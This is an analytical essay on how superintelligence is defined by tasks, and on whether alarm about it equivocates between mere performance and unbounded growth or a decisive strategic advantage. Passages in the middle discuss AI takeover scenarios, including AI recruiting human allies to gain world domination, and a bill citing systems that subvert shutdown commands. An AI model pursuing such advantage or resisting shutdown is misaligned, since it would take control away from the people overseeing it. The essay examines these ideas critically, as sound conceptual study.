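# Task-based definitions of superintelligence and the charge of equivocation

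## What superintelligence was meant to mean, and why its definition is disputed

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence, usually imagined as a computer system, that far exceeds human beings at thinking. It would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks. Philosophers and computer scientists have discussed such systems since the mid-twentieth century, mostly to ask whether people could keep control of them. Some writers use the word for a level of performance, while others use it for something that keeps improving and that nobody could stop. Critics suspect that the case for alarm depends on shifting from one meaning to the other.

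In 1951, Alan Turing warned, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He supposed that people might keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, but thought that the species would still feel greatly humbled. In one of the earliest statements of the idea, Turing thus distinguished machines surpassing human intelligence from people losing control of them.

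### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good (1965) gave the first careful definition. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever." The definition compares what the machine can do with what the cleverest person can do, and requires the machine to do far better at every intellectual activity. It does not specify how the machine works. Elsewhere in the paper, Good speculated that the machine would use vast artificial neural circuitry, perhaps with tiny radio transmitters linking the parts, but a machine built on other principles would also meet his definition.

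In the next sentence, Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself. He wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and that human intelligence would fall far behind. A machine that surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity does, by definition, surpass everyone at machine design. Good inferred the explosion from the definition rather than including it, and whether it happens also depends on how much each new designer can improve on the one before.

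Good made a similar distinction between his ultraintelligent machine and one that merely equals a person. B. V. Bowden said on British television in 1962 that building a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of making human brains. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical. But he thought that anyone who could build one could probably achieve ultraintelligence for double the cost, and that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion.

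Elsewhere Good was less careful to separate the definition from what he expected to follow. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and wrote that an ultraintelligent machine is "by definition" worth far more. He suggested a value of one megakeynes, or a million Keyneses. The definition doesn't support this, because it covers only the machine's ability at intellectual activities, while its worth also depends on what people let it do and what it then does. Good conceded as much in the same sentence when he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value might be negative. His best-known prediction, that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, was also conditional. It held only if the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control."

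Good also noticed that winning at a task can show very little about intelligence. A chess program might sometimes beat a grandmaster with a memorized opening trap, which he called a hollow victory. He proposed shuffling the pieces on the back rank into one of 1,440 essentially distinct starting positions, so that learning openings by rote would not help. Anyone who defines intelligence by activities has to make similar choices about what counts as doing them.

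### Bostrom's definition and what it leaves open

Writers now usually cite the definition in a popular 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) quotes the definition, by which an intellect is a superintelligence if, in "virtually all domains of interest", it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans."

Bostrom offered this definition tentatively, and it is looser than Good's at nearly every point. "Virtually all" replaces "all", so a system may have a few weak spots. "Intellect" replaces "machine", which lets in biologically enhanced people and perhaps very well organised groups of them. Good compared the machine with the cleverest person, but Bostrom wrote only "humans", which leaves unclear whether the standard is a typical person or the best expert. The definition also doesn't specify how large a margin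 counts as "greatly" or whose interest makes a domain count. It does exclude the chess program Deep Fritz, Bostrom's own example, because the program is good only at chess.

Bostrom deliberately left other gaps in the definition. He said it doesn't specify how anyone would build a superintelligence or whether it would be conscious, because his book concerned "the causal antecedents and consequences of superintelligence", meaning what might bring it about and what it might do to the world. This is a sensible division of labour, but readers easily miss that it separates world-changing effects from the meaning of the word, so anyone who predicts those effects has to argue for them. Bostrom did so in later chapters, with many qualifications, but people who borrow the word often leave out both the arguments and the qualifications.

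### The two properties that made the word alarming

A machine that is better than everyone at everything might still pose no great danger. Suppose that it is far ahead of the best human experts in every field when it first appears, but has not improved twenty years later. Suppose also that it runs in one building, that its owners can turn it off, and that rival firms have machines nearly as good. It would satisfy Bostrom's definition, but arguments for catastrophe usually assume a machine with two additional properties.

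One of them is unbounded growth. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, describes the view that machines more intelligent than humans will set off "an explosion to ever-greater levels of intelligence", as each generation of machines creates more intelligent ones. The claim is that this process meets no limit anywhere near the human level, so people would fall further and further behind and never catch up. The growth need not be infinite, so the claim is compatible with physical limits on how much computing a given amount of matter can do.

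Feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion. In the discussion under her post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the researcher Katja Grace pointed out that money also makes more money, and asked why we should expect steady growth from investments but an abrupt explosion from intelligence. One participant answered that using intelligence to improve one's own mind is an entirely new field of investment, and that modern economic growth, which looks steady from inside, would look explosive to someone from a premodern society. This answer is reasonable, but it concerns economics and engineering and does not follow from a definition.

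The other property is a decisive strategic advantage. This is Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other respects that is large enough for complete world domination. It describes how one party stands toward all the others, so it depends on the others as well. The same reading group tried to find historical examples and could not agree on any. One commenter proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men with better technology twice brought down an empire. Others objected that the Spaniards had brought diseases to which they themselves were immune, and that local rebels had joined them in droves. (Years later Daniel Kokotajlo, who has since become known for his AI forecasts, replied that an AI could find human allies too.)

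The group also discussed the short period when only the United States had atomic bombs. One participant suggested that the country could have dominated the world by using them without restraint. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and might well have survived losing a few cities. Grace added that even if the plan had worked, the winner would have been a large country, and a small group would have found it hard to do the same.

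These are amateur exchanges about counterfactual history and don't settle anything about AI, but they do show what kinds of facts determine whether an advantage is decisive, such as immunity to disease, the loyalties of third parties, and how much damage the other side can withstand. A list of tasks on which one party outperforms another doesn't include those facts.

Arguments for catastrophe need both properties. If a system stops improving soon after it surpasses people, they have time to study it and build defences. If it cannot overpower anyone, people can repair a flaw in its goals. In Müller and Cannon's reconstruction of the standard argument that AI threatens human survival, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect "and it would be out of human control." Bostrom's definition explains what "superintelligent" means in that premise, but it does not support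 the claim about control.

### Thin and thick senses

In what this report calls the thin sense, a superintelligence is a system that outperforms a human baseline on stated tasks. The baseline is particular people with particular tools and a particular amount of time. In the thick sense, the system also has unbounded growth, a decisive strategic advantage, or both. Good and Bostrom both gave thin, if vague, definitions and then argued that superintelligence in the thick sense would or might follow.

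There is nothing wrong with a word that has two senses. The trouble starts when both turn up in a single argument. Take Anna, who has a doctorate in history:

- Anna is a doctor.
- Doctors can prescribe antibiotics.
- Therefore Anna can prescribe antibiotics.

Each premise is true as people would ordinarily read it, but the conclusion is false. "Doctor" means someone with a doctorate in the first line and a physician in the second. If the word has the same meaning in both lines, one of the premises is false, because Anna is not a physician and historians with doctorates cannot prescribe anything. Logicians call this fallacy equivocation. It is hard to spot because a reader who checks the premises one at a time will find nothing to object to.

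The argument about Anna can be repaired, though, by adding the premise that she also holds a medical licence. If she does, the conclusion is true because of the licence, which somebody would have to check separately. A bridging premise is a claim like this one, which connects one sense of a word to a property that belongs to the other sense, and it needs its own evidence.

The corresponding worry about superintelligence is that a writer shows that a system is superintelligent in the thin sense, for example because it outperforms experts at a long list of tasks, and then assumes without argument that it is superintelligent in the thick sense. Here too, a bridging premise might justify the step. Perhaps any system that is good enough at the right tasks would grow without limit, or could defeat all opposition. Those are claims about the world, and they may be true. A defender of the alarming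 conclusion has to supply them, but a critic who shows only that the word has two senses has not refuted them.

Equivocation within one argument is different from disagreement between people who use the same word, although each encourages the other. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe an "illusion of consensus" in which researchers seem to share a goal because they share a term, but want different things. Their main target is AGI, but they say that similar disputes affect "superintelligence". They do not think better definitions would solve the problem, because people who define these terms differently often disagree about what AI should be for. That seems right about research goals, but someone making an argument about AI's dangers can still be asked to keep to one meaning from the premises to the conclusion.

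### The normal-technology view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attack the concept of superintelligence in *AI as Normal Technology*, a widely discussed essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform economies and societies too, over decades. They reject treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. They offer their title as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a recommendation to treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, which they say requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that intelligence is not well defined when comparing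 species, let alone measurable on a single scale, and that what matters for AI's effects is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities, meaning what systems can do on tasks, are likely to increase indefinitely, but deny that power must increase with them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible", depending on the definition.

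An obvious reply to that qualification is to pick a better definition, one that lists the tasks and specifies which people the system must beat, by how much, with what tools and in how much time. The idea of a machine that passed such a test would be coherent, and whether anyone can build one would be an empirical question. Good's definition was already of this kind, and Bostrom's was a looser version. But a system could pass the test and still be in Anna's position, with a genuine title and no power to prescribe. The remaining questions are whether task-based definitions rescue the concept of superintelligence and, if they do, how much of what made it alarming we have to give up.

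## How definitions by task are built

Good's definition, Bostrom's and nearly every later definition by task fit one template. A system is superintelligent if it exceeds a baseline *B* by a margin *M* on a share *S* of a set of tasks *T*, within stated limits on cost and time. For Good's ultraintelligent machine, *T* is every intellectual activity, *B* is the cleverest person, *M* is the word "far" and *S* is 100%. Good set no limit on cost or time, so a machine could qualify even if each chess move took it a year and cost millions of dollars.

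To apply the template, someone scores the system and the baseline on each task. The system wins a task if it beats the baseline by at least *M* within the limits on cost and time. Its share is the number of tasks it wins divided by the number in *T* or, if tasks are weighted, the weight of the tasks it wins divided by the total weight. The system has to win nearly every task, and a very high score on one doesn't make up for failing to win another, as it could if the scores were averaged. When a definition leaves one of the letters blank, whoever applies it has to fill it in.

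### Charters and petitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter reserves the term AGI for "highly autonomous" systems that do better than humans at "most economically valuable work". Although this isn't a definition of superintelligence, outperforming people at most work sounds like more than the human-level performance that AGI usually means. *T* is economically valuable work and *S* is "most", presumably more than half. The charter doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, or by how much. "Highly autonomous" falls outside the template because it concerns how much supervision the system needs. OpenAI published new principles in April 2026 that put less stress on AGI, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but people still quote the 2018 wording.

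In the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) raised two objections to defining AGI by economically valuable work. Some abilities that people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. And a system that can do valuable work produces no economic value until someone deploys it, which legal or social barriers may prevent. They prefer to measure what a system can do, which separates its capability from its power.

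"Can do" is also ambiguous. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert-level in theory but perhaps only competent in practice, because most users couldn't write prompts that got the best out of it. A definition should therefore specify whether a result counts if it took a skilled user to get it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, finds that performance definitions generally don't specify this.

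The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition with more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". The statement itself doesn't define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". "All humans" might mean each person separately or everyone working together, and outperforming everyone together would be far harder. This vagueness does little harm in a petition, but a regulator enforcing the ban would need numbers. The definition is also thin in the sense defined earlier, because it doesn't mention controllability, which appears instead as a condition for lifting the ban.

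### Putting numbers in the blanks

Morris and colleagues replaced "humans" with percentiles. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent one performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms 100% of humans. Above the lowest level, they compare the system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its English writing against that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow. A system that is superhuman and general is an artificial superintelligence, or ASI. *M* is practically zero here, because the system only has to be slightly better than the best person.

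They are much less exact about *T* and *S*. A general system must handle a "wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills. They expect the pass mark to be a very high percentage of tasks but probably not 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent. They also suggest that an ASI might do things no human can, such as communicating with animals, and they count this as outperforming everyone. That follows from their definition, but it lets anyone raise the share of tasks a system passes by adding tasks to *T* that the system can do and people can't.

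*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports an objection by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel that this scheme makes generality all or nothing. They instead propose five levels of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. This seems an improvement, because a system that is superhuman at half of all cognitive tasks doesn't fit naturally under either "narrow" or "general".

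*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more damaging objection that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the party claiming success chooses the set. The paper adds that definitions of this kind have never required a system to face a task its designers did not anticipate. This is slightly unfair to Morris and colleagues, who proposed a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks, though they did not build one.

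The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, goes furthest in filling in the blanks. It has five milestones:

- An Automated Coder can replace an AI company's entire coding staff, using 5% of the company's compute (its supply of computing power).
- A Superhuman AI Researcher can also replace the human researchers. It chooses and interprets experiments as well as the company's best researcher would, on 1% of the compute.
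- A Superintelligent AI Researcher is ahead of the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median one.
- A Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An ASI is ahead of the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

"Twice the gap" needs a unit. For researchers, the project works out what percentile the AI would occupy among humans and converts it into standard deviations, a measure of spread, on a bell curve. It then requires

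*s*(AI) − *s*(best) = 2 × (*s*(best) − *s*(median)),

where *s* is the number of standard deviations above the median. If the best researcher is 3 above the median, the AI must be 9 above. On a bell curve only about one person in nine billion billion is that far out, so the project imagines drawing researchers from an endless supply of parallel Earths. The formula is exact, but no tester could check it against real people. For ASI the project asks only that the system be "qualitatively" twice as far ahead.

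For the two broad milestones, the project defines "virtually all cognitive tasks" as 95% of remote jobs in the United States. The system gets the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, and must then fully automate those jobs. A TED-AI needn't do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI-relevant compute.

The group's later wordings are looser. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the Automated Coder at the point where a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar test for the Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A company could meet either condition and still do better with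 people and AI together, so the tests don't show that the people are obsolete, which is how the 2025 version described researchers at this point.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, another Google DeepMind paper, considered a test that would come closer to showing this. A system would count as an ASI only if adding a large group of people made practically no difference to its performance. They set this test aside, partly because it put the bar higher than they wanted, and instead compared ASI with large groups of experts. Their example is a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably do better than such a group on virtually all tasks, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The bar rose from the best individual in the earlier DeepMind paper to something like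 an entire research field in this one, and Shane Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both.

| Definition | Term | Tasks (*T*) | Baseline (*B*) | Margin (*M*) | Share (*S*) | Cost and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | AGI | economically valuable work | humans | any | most | not stated |
| Morris and colleagues | ASI | non-physical tasks | every human | any | very high, not fixed | not stated |
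| Future of Life Institute | superintelligence | cognitive tasks | all humans | "significantly" | essentially all | not stated |
| AI Futures Project | ASI | remote jobs in the US | best humans | twice the gap from median to best | 95% | a large company's resources, three months to prepare |
| Genewein and colleagues | ASI | tasks of human interest | tens of thousands of experts for ten years | any, but reliably | virtually all | about a tenth of the experts' time |

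None of the five definitions mentions unbounded growth or a decisive strategic advantage.

### The word in law and politics

Legislators have been less careful to exclude those properties. In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Sanders' office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presented it as a way to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". Under the sponsors' summary, also called *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system counts as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a "broad range" of domains or tasks, or if it could easily be modified to reach that level. A system also counts if it is capable enough to "plan and execute the disempowerment of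 humanity".

The first definition is by task, and its bar is unusually low. A system only has to match people, and only on a broad range of tasks, which is much less than virtually all of them. The definition therefore covers most of what other writers call AGI. The second is about power and comes close to requiring a decisive strategic advantage. A legislator might have good reasons to ban both kinds of system, but using one name for both invites equivocation.

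Small changes in wording can change which systems a definition covers. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, Sanders' office described the banned systems as ones that "surpass human intelligence", which would leave out a system that only equals it. The statement also included systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". The bill treats such traits as "precursors" of superintelligence and would ban systems that have them. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the banned traits. If so, the ban would cover systems that fall well short of every ASI definition in the table.

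The White House uses the term so broadly that it includes spam filters and keeps no part of the template. An executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence" without changing the legal definition of AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

### Counting economic work

Anyone who defines superintelligence or AGI by work needs a way to add up very different tasks. Suppose an office has ten tasks. Nine are routine, such as scheduling and filing, and take up half the hours at $20 an hour. The tenth, negotiating contracts, takes up the other half at $100 an hour. An AI that does the nine routine tasks has automated 90% of the work by number of tasks, 50% by hours and about 17% by wages. Whether it does "most economically valuable work", the phrase in OpenAI's charter, depends on which measure we use. The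 word "valuable" suggests wages, but the charter doesn't specify.

Counting tasks is the weakest of these methods, because the result depends on how the work is divided. If a consultant splits contract negotiation into ten separate tasks, the AI's share of the task count falls from 90% to 47%, although the AI hasn't changed. Measuring by hours or wages avoids this problem, since splitting a task also splits its hours and pay.

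Wages have a different weakness because automation changes them. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year, and they expect the tasks that still need people to become economic bottlenecks. Work that AI does well would then become cheap, while the remaining human work might become more expensive. An AI's share of valuable work, measured at the prices of the time, could shrink because the AI had succeeded. An evaluator can prevent this by using wages from a fixed date. The AI Futures Project does something similar when it imagines placing its systems in the present-day economy.

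Automating today's tasks is also different from doing a whole job. Someone in a job has to notice what needs doing, fit tasks together and take on new duties as they come up. If every job consisted of twenty tasks and an AI could do nineteen of them in each, it could automate 95% of tasks without fully automating any job. Errors also accumulate over a series of steps. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete twenty steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time, if the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. And when machines take over old tasks, employers often give people new ones, so a list of today's tasks gradually stops describing the jobs.

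AI researchers give very different forecasts for tasks and for jobs. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median date for machines to do better than people "in every possible task" without help was 2047, but their median date for full automation of every occupation to become possible was 2116. Many forecasters now expect both much sooner. But if machines outperformed people at every possible task, including coordinating the work within a job, all occupations should become fully automatable soon afterward, not 69 years later. The respondents probably pictured a list of separate tasks when answering the first question and working life when answering the second.

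### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test that comes closer to actual work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, and reports the share of projects on which evaluators judge the AI's result at least as good as the professional's. In the template's terms, *T* is a sample of remote freelance projects, *B* is one paid professional, and *M* is zero. The index has no pass mark.

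In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *AISN 65*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, concluded that AI could not yet automate most economically valuable work, despite its high scores on narrow benchmarks. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3% at high effort. It listed both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21%.

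A sixteenfold rise in little over a year makes it hard to argue that AI can answer test questions but will never manage whole projects. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because an agent that scored 100% would have matched individual freelancers, while every ASI definition in the table requires outperforming the best people or large groups of them. The score also counts small and large projects equally. Freelance projects are also among the easier kinds of work to hand over, because a client has already decided what to ask for.

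### One system under four definitions

Suppose a company builds a system called Ledger and tests it on 1,000 tasks that together make up all remote work. With hardly any supervision, Ledger narrowly beats the best human at 950 of them. At the other 50, which include deciding what a firm should make and calming an angry client, it does worse than an ordinary professional. Those 50 tasks account for 40% of the wages paid for remote work. Ledger therefore beats the best human at 95% of tasks by number but only 60% when tasks are weighted by wages, and the average task it loses pays nearly thirteen times as much as the average task it wins.

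Ledger is an AGI under OpenAI's charter if remote work stands for the whole economy. Both 95% and 60% are "most", so weighting the tasks by wages makes no difference. It would have mattered if the 50 tasks had earned 55% of wages.

Ledger is probably an ASI under Morris and colleagues' scheme. They don't weight tasks by pay, and 95% is plausibly the kind of very high share they have in mind. But they haven't said exactly what share is enough, and Ledger could fail if learning new skills is one of the 50 tasks it can't do. They also write that a tester can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot, so a strict tester could use any of the 50 as evidence against Ledger.

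Ledger is not an ASI by the AI Futures Project's definition, because it is only slightly better than the best humans and would have to beat them by twice the gap between the best and the median professional. Whether it is a TED-AI depends on how the 50 tasks are distributed across jobs. If they all belong to 5% of jobs, Ledger can automate the other 95% and qualifies. If every job includes at least one of them, it can't fully automate any job. The test results are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from the 95% or the 60% which is true.

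Going by its sponsors' summary, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make Ledger illegal, probably well before Ledger won its 950th task, since matching people across a broad range of tasks is enough. The company could not defend itself by proving that Ledger is unable to overthrow governments, because either condition in the summary is sufficient.

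## Which tasks count: no-free-lunch theorems and universal intelligence

Somebody had to choose the 1,000 tasks on which the imaginary company tested Ledger. A critic who distrusts such lists might instead require a superintelligence to be better than people at every possible task, which is close to Good's phrase "all the intellectual activities." No system could meet this requirement if we take it literally, and a family of mathematical results from the 1990s shows why.

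### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, studied programs that search for good solutions to a problem, such as a short route through a list of cities. They treated a problem as a function *f* that gives each possible solution a value, and an algorithm as a rule that picks the next solution to try from the results so far. They proved that for any two algorithms *a* and *b*,

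Σ *P*(*y* | *f*, *m*, *a*) = Σ *P*(*y* | *f*, *m*, *b*),

where both sums run over every possible *f*. Here *m* is the number of different solutions tried, *y* is the list of values found, in order, and *P* is the probability of finding that list. Since the two sides are equal for every list, all algorithms have the same average score, however we turn the lists into scores. Picking solutions at random does as well as the most carefully designed method.

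The theorem has several conditions. There must be finitely many possible solutions and values, which Wolpert and Macready say is automatic on a digital computer. For functions on the real numbers, *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that the theorem holds only in a few extreme cases. Trying the same solution again doesn't count as a step. The score can depend only on the values found, not on how long the search took, so a machine that runs the same search a thousand times faster gets the same score. Finally, every possible *f* counts equally.

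A small example shows why the theorem is true. Three closed boxes each hold a 0 or a 1, and someone opens them one at a time until they find a 1 or run out of boxes. There are eight ways to fill the boxes, all equally likely. The table shows how many boxes the person opens in each case, using three different search orders.

| Contents (left, middle, right) | Order A: left, middle, right | Order B: middle, right, left | Order C: right, left, middle |
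|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 001 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 010 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 14 | 14 |

Each order requires opening 1.75 boxes on average, and so would any other. Changing the order partway through doesn't help, because the contents of an open box carry no information about the rest.

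Now suppose that a 1 never appears to the left of a 0. The only possible fillings are then 000, 001, 011 and 111. Order C averages 1.5 boxes on these and order A averages 2.25, so C is ahead by 0.75. On the other four fillings C averages 2 and A averages 1.25, so C is behind by the same amount.

The template in the previous section counts the tasks a system wins instead of averaging its scores, so the theorem doesn't force a tie. Order B beats A on three fillings and loses on two. Wolpert and Macready allow that one algorithm might beat another in this way, winning narrowly on many problems and losing badly on a few. But C also beats B by three to two, and A beats C by three to two, so counting wins over every possible problem gives a circular ranking.

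### LeCun, Chollet and Hassabis on generality

Some AI researchers conclude from such results, or from the limits of the human mind, that no intelligence is general. The best known is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, who said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks the phrase really refers to human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search far ahead. He had earlier called the term AGI "kind of a misnomer" in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

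François Chollet, who designs tests of machine intelligence, takes a milder view. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a position paper that LeCun co-wrote, quote his 2019 remark that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense". Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, allowing for what it already knew and how much experience it had. On this definition, it makes no sense to ask how intelligent something is until we have chosen a scope. (He has used related reasoning against an intelligence explosion.)

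Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, answered LeCun on X in December 2025. He called LeCun "just plain incorrect" and accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which is the ability to act well in every computable environment. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite, practical system to specialise to some degree. He called a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He thought human brains and today's large AI models both qualify, because they are approximately Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any program. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

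Goldfeder and colleagues replied that people have neither kind of intelligence. They wrote that even if a brain is roughly a Turing machine, its finite memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, and that people feel that their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their blind spots.

Hassabis was right that the two ideas are different, but his own is easy to satisfy. An old laptop with a suitable learning program could also learn anything computable if it had unlimited time, memory and data. This kind of generality can't distinguish between a superintelligence, a person and the laptop. To tell them apart, we have to restore the limits on time, memory and data.

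The argument about the sliver has the opposite fault, because nearly all possible problems are patternless. Of the 2^1000 strings of a thousand 0s and 1s, fewer than one in a thousand could come from a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Any physical system, even a computer the size of the Earth, could solve only a sliver of such problems, so the argument doesn't identify a limit specific to people. Chess is better evidence of such a limit, because it has plenty of structure and people are still bad at it compared with computers. But that supports superintelligence in the thin sense, since it shows how far a system can surpass the best human.

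### The real world is not a uniform draw

The usual reply to the no-free-lunch theorem is that nobody faces a random draw from all possible problems. Tomorrow's weather tends to resemble today's, and a drug that helped the last thousand patients will probably help the next one.

Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state exactly when algorithms tie. If the functions in a finite set are equally likely, all algorithms do equally well on average if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling a function's values among the solutions always gives a function in the set. The fillings 001, 010 and 100 form such a set, and each order in the table takes two boxes on average to search them. The fillings 000, 001, 011 and 111 don't, because shuffling 001 can give 010. Only 15 of the 255 nonempty sets of fillings are closed under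 permutation, and the proportion becomes negligible for larger problems. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed in this way.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems give no reason to believe in a uniform distribution, but denies that pointing out the lack of one settles which algorithm to use. Someone who knows only that the person filling the boxes has a habit still can't tell whether to start on the left or the right. The habit helps only a searcher whose order happens to fit it, and if we average over every possible habit, all the orders tie again.

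Wolpert imagines two professors, Smith and Jones, who design search algorithms. Smith's have usually beaten Jones's. Possible universes in which that record reverses from now on are as numerous as those in which it continues, so we need an assumption about the universe to conclude that Smith's algorithms will probably keep winning. Anyone who tests an AI on a sample of tasks and infers that it will outperform people on others needs the same kind of assumption.

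It is a very good assumption. Wolpert remarks that scientists debate almost every other preference built into learning algorithms, but that nobody debates judging methods by how well they predict data outside the training set. A critic who rejected the assumption to deny that any machine could be superintelligent would also have no reason to prefer a doctor's diagnosis to a coin toss. The theorem does not rule out a machine that is far better than people at the problems this world contains, only one that is better at every possible problem.

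### The Legg-Hutter measure

Another way to avoid the tie is to keep every computable task and weight them unequally. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took this approach. They described intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned the description into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*.

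- π is the agent, a rule that chooses each action from everything that has happened so far.
- Υ(π), pronounced upsilon of pi, is the agent's intelligence.
- μ is an environment. It determines both how the world responds to the agent and how much reward the agent gets, as a game does with its rules and scoring.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward is at most 1.
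- *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in the environment, from 0 to 1.

The weights heavily favour simple environments. An environment with *K* = 3 has a weight of 2^(−3), or 1/8, which is 128 times the weight of one with *K* = 10, 2^(−10) or 1/1,024. An agent that earns half the available reward in a three-bit environment adds 0.0625 to its score, as much as it would add by earning all the reward in 64 ten-bit environments. There can be far more ten-bit environments than three-bit ones, though, so together they may still matter.

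The tasks people care about are much more complex than that. Suppose the shortest program for playing chess against a particular opponent is 1,000 bits long. Winning every game would then add at most 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), to an agent's score. The agent's ability would raise its score noticeably only if it also helped in much simpler environments.

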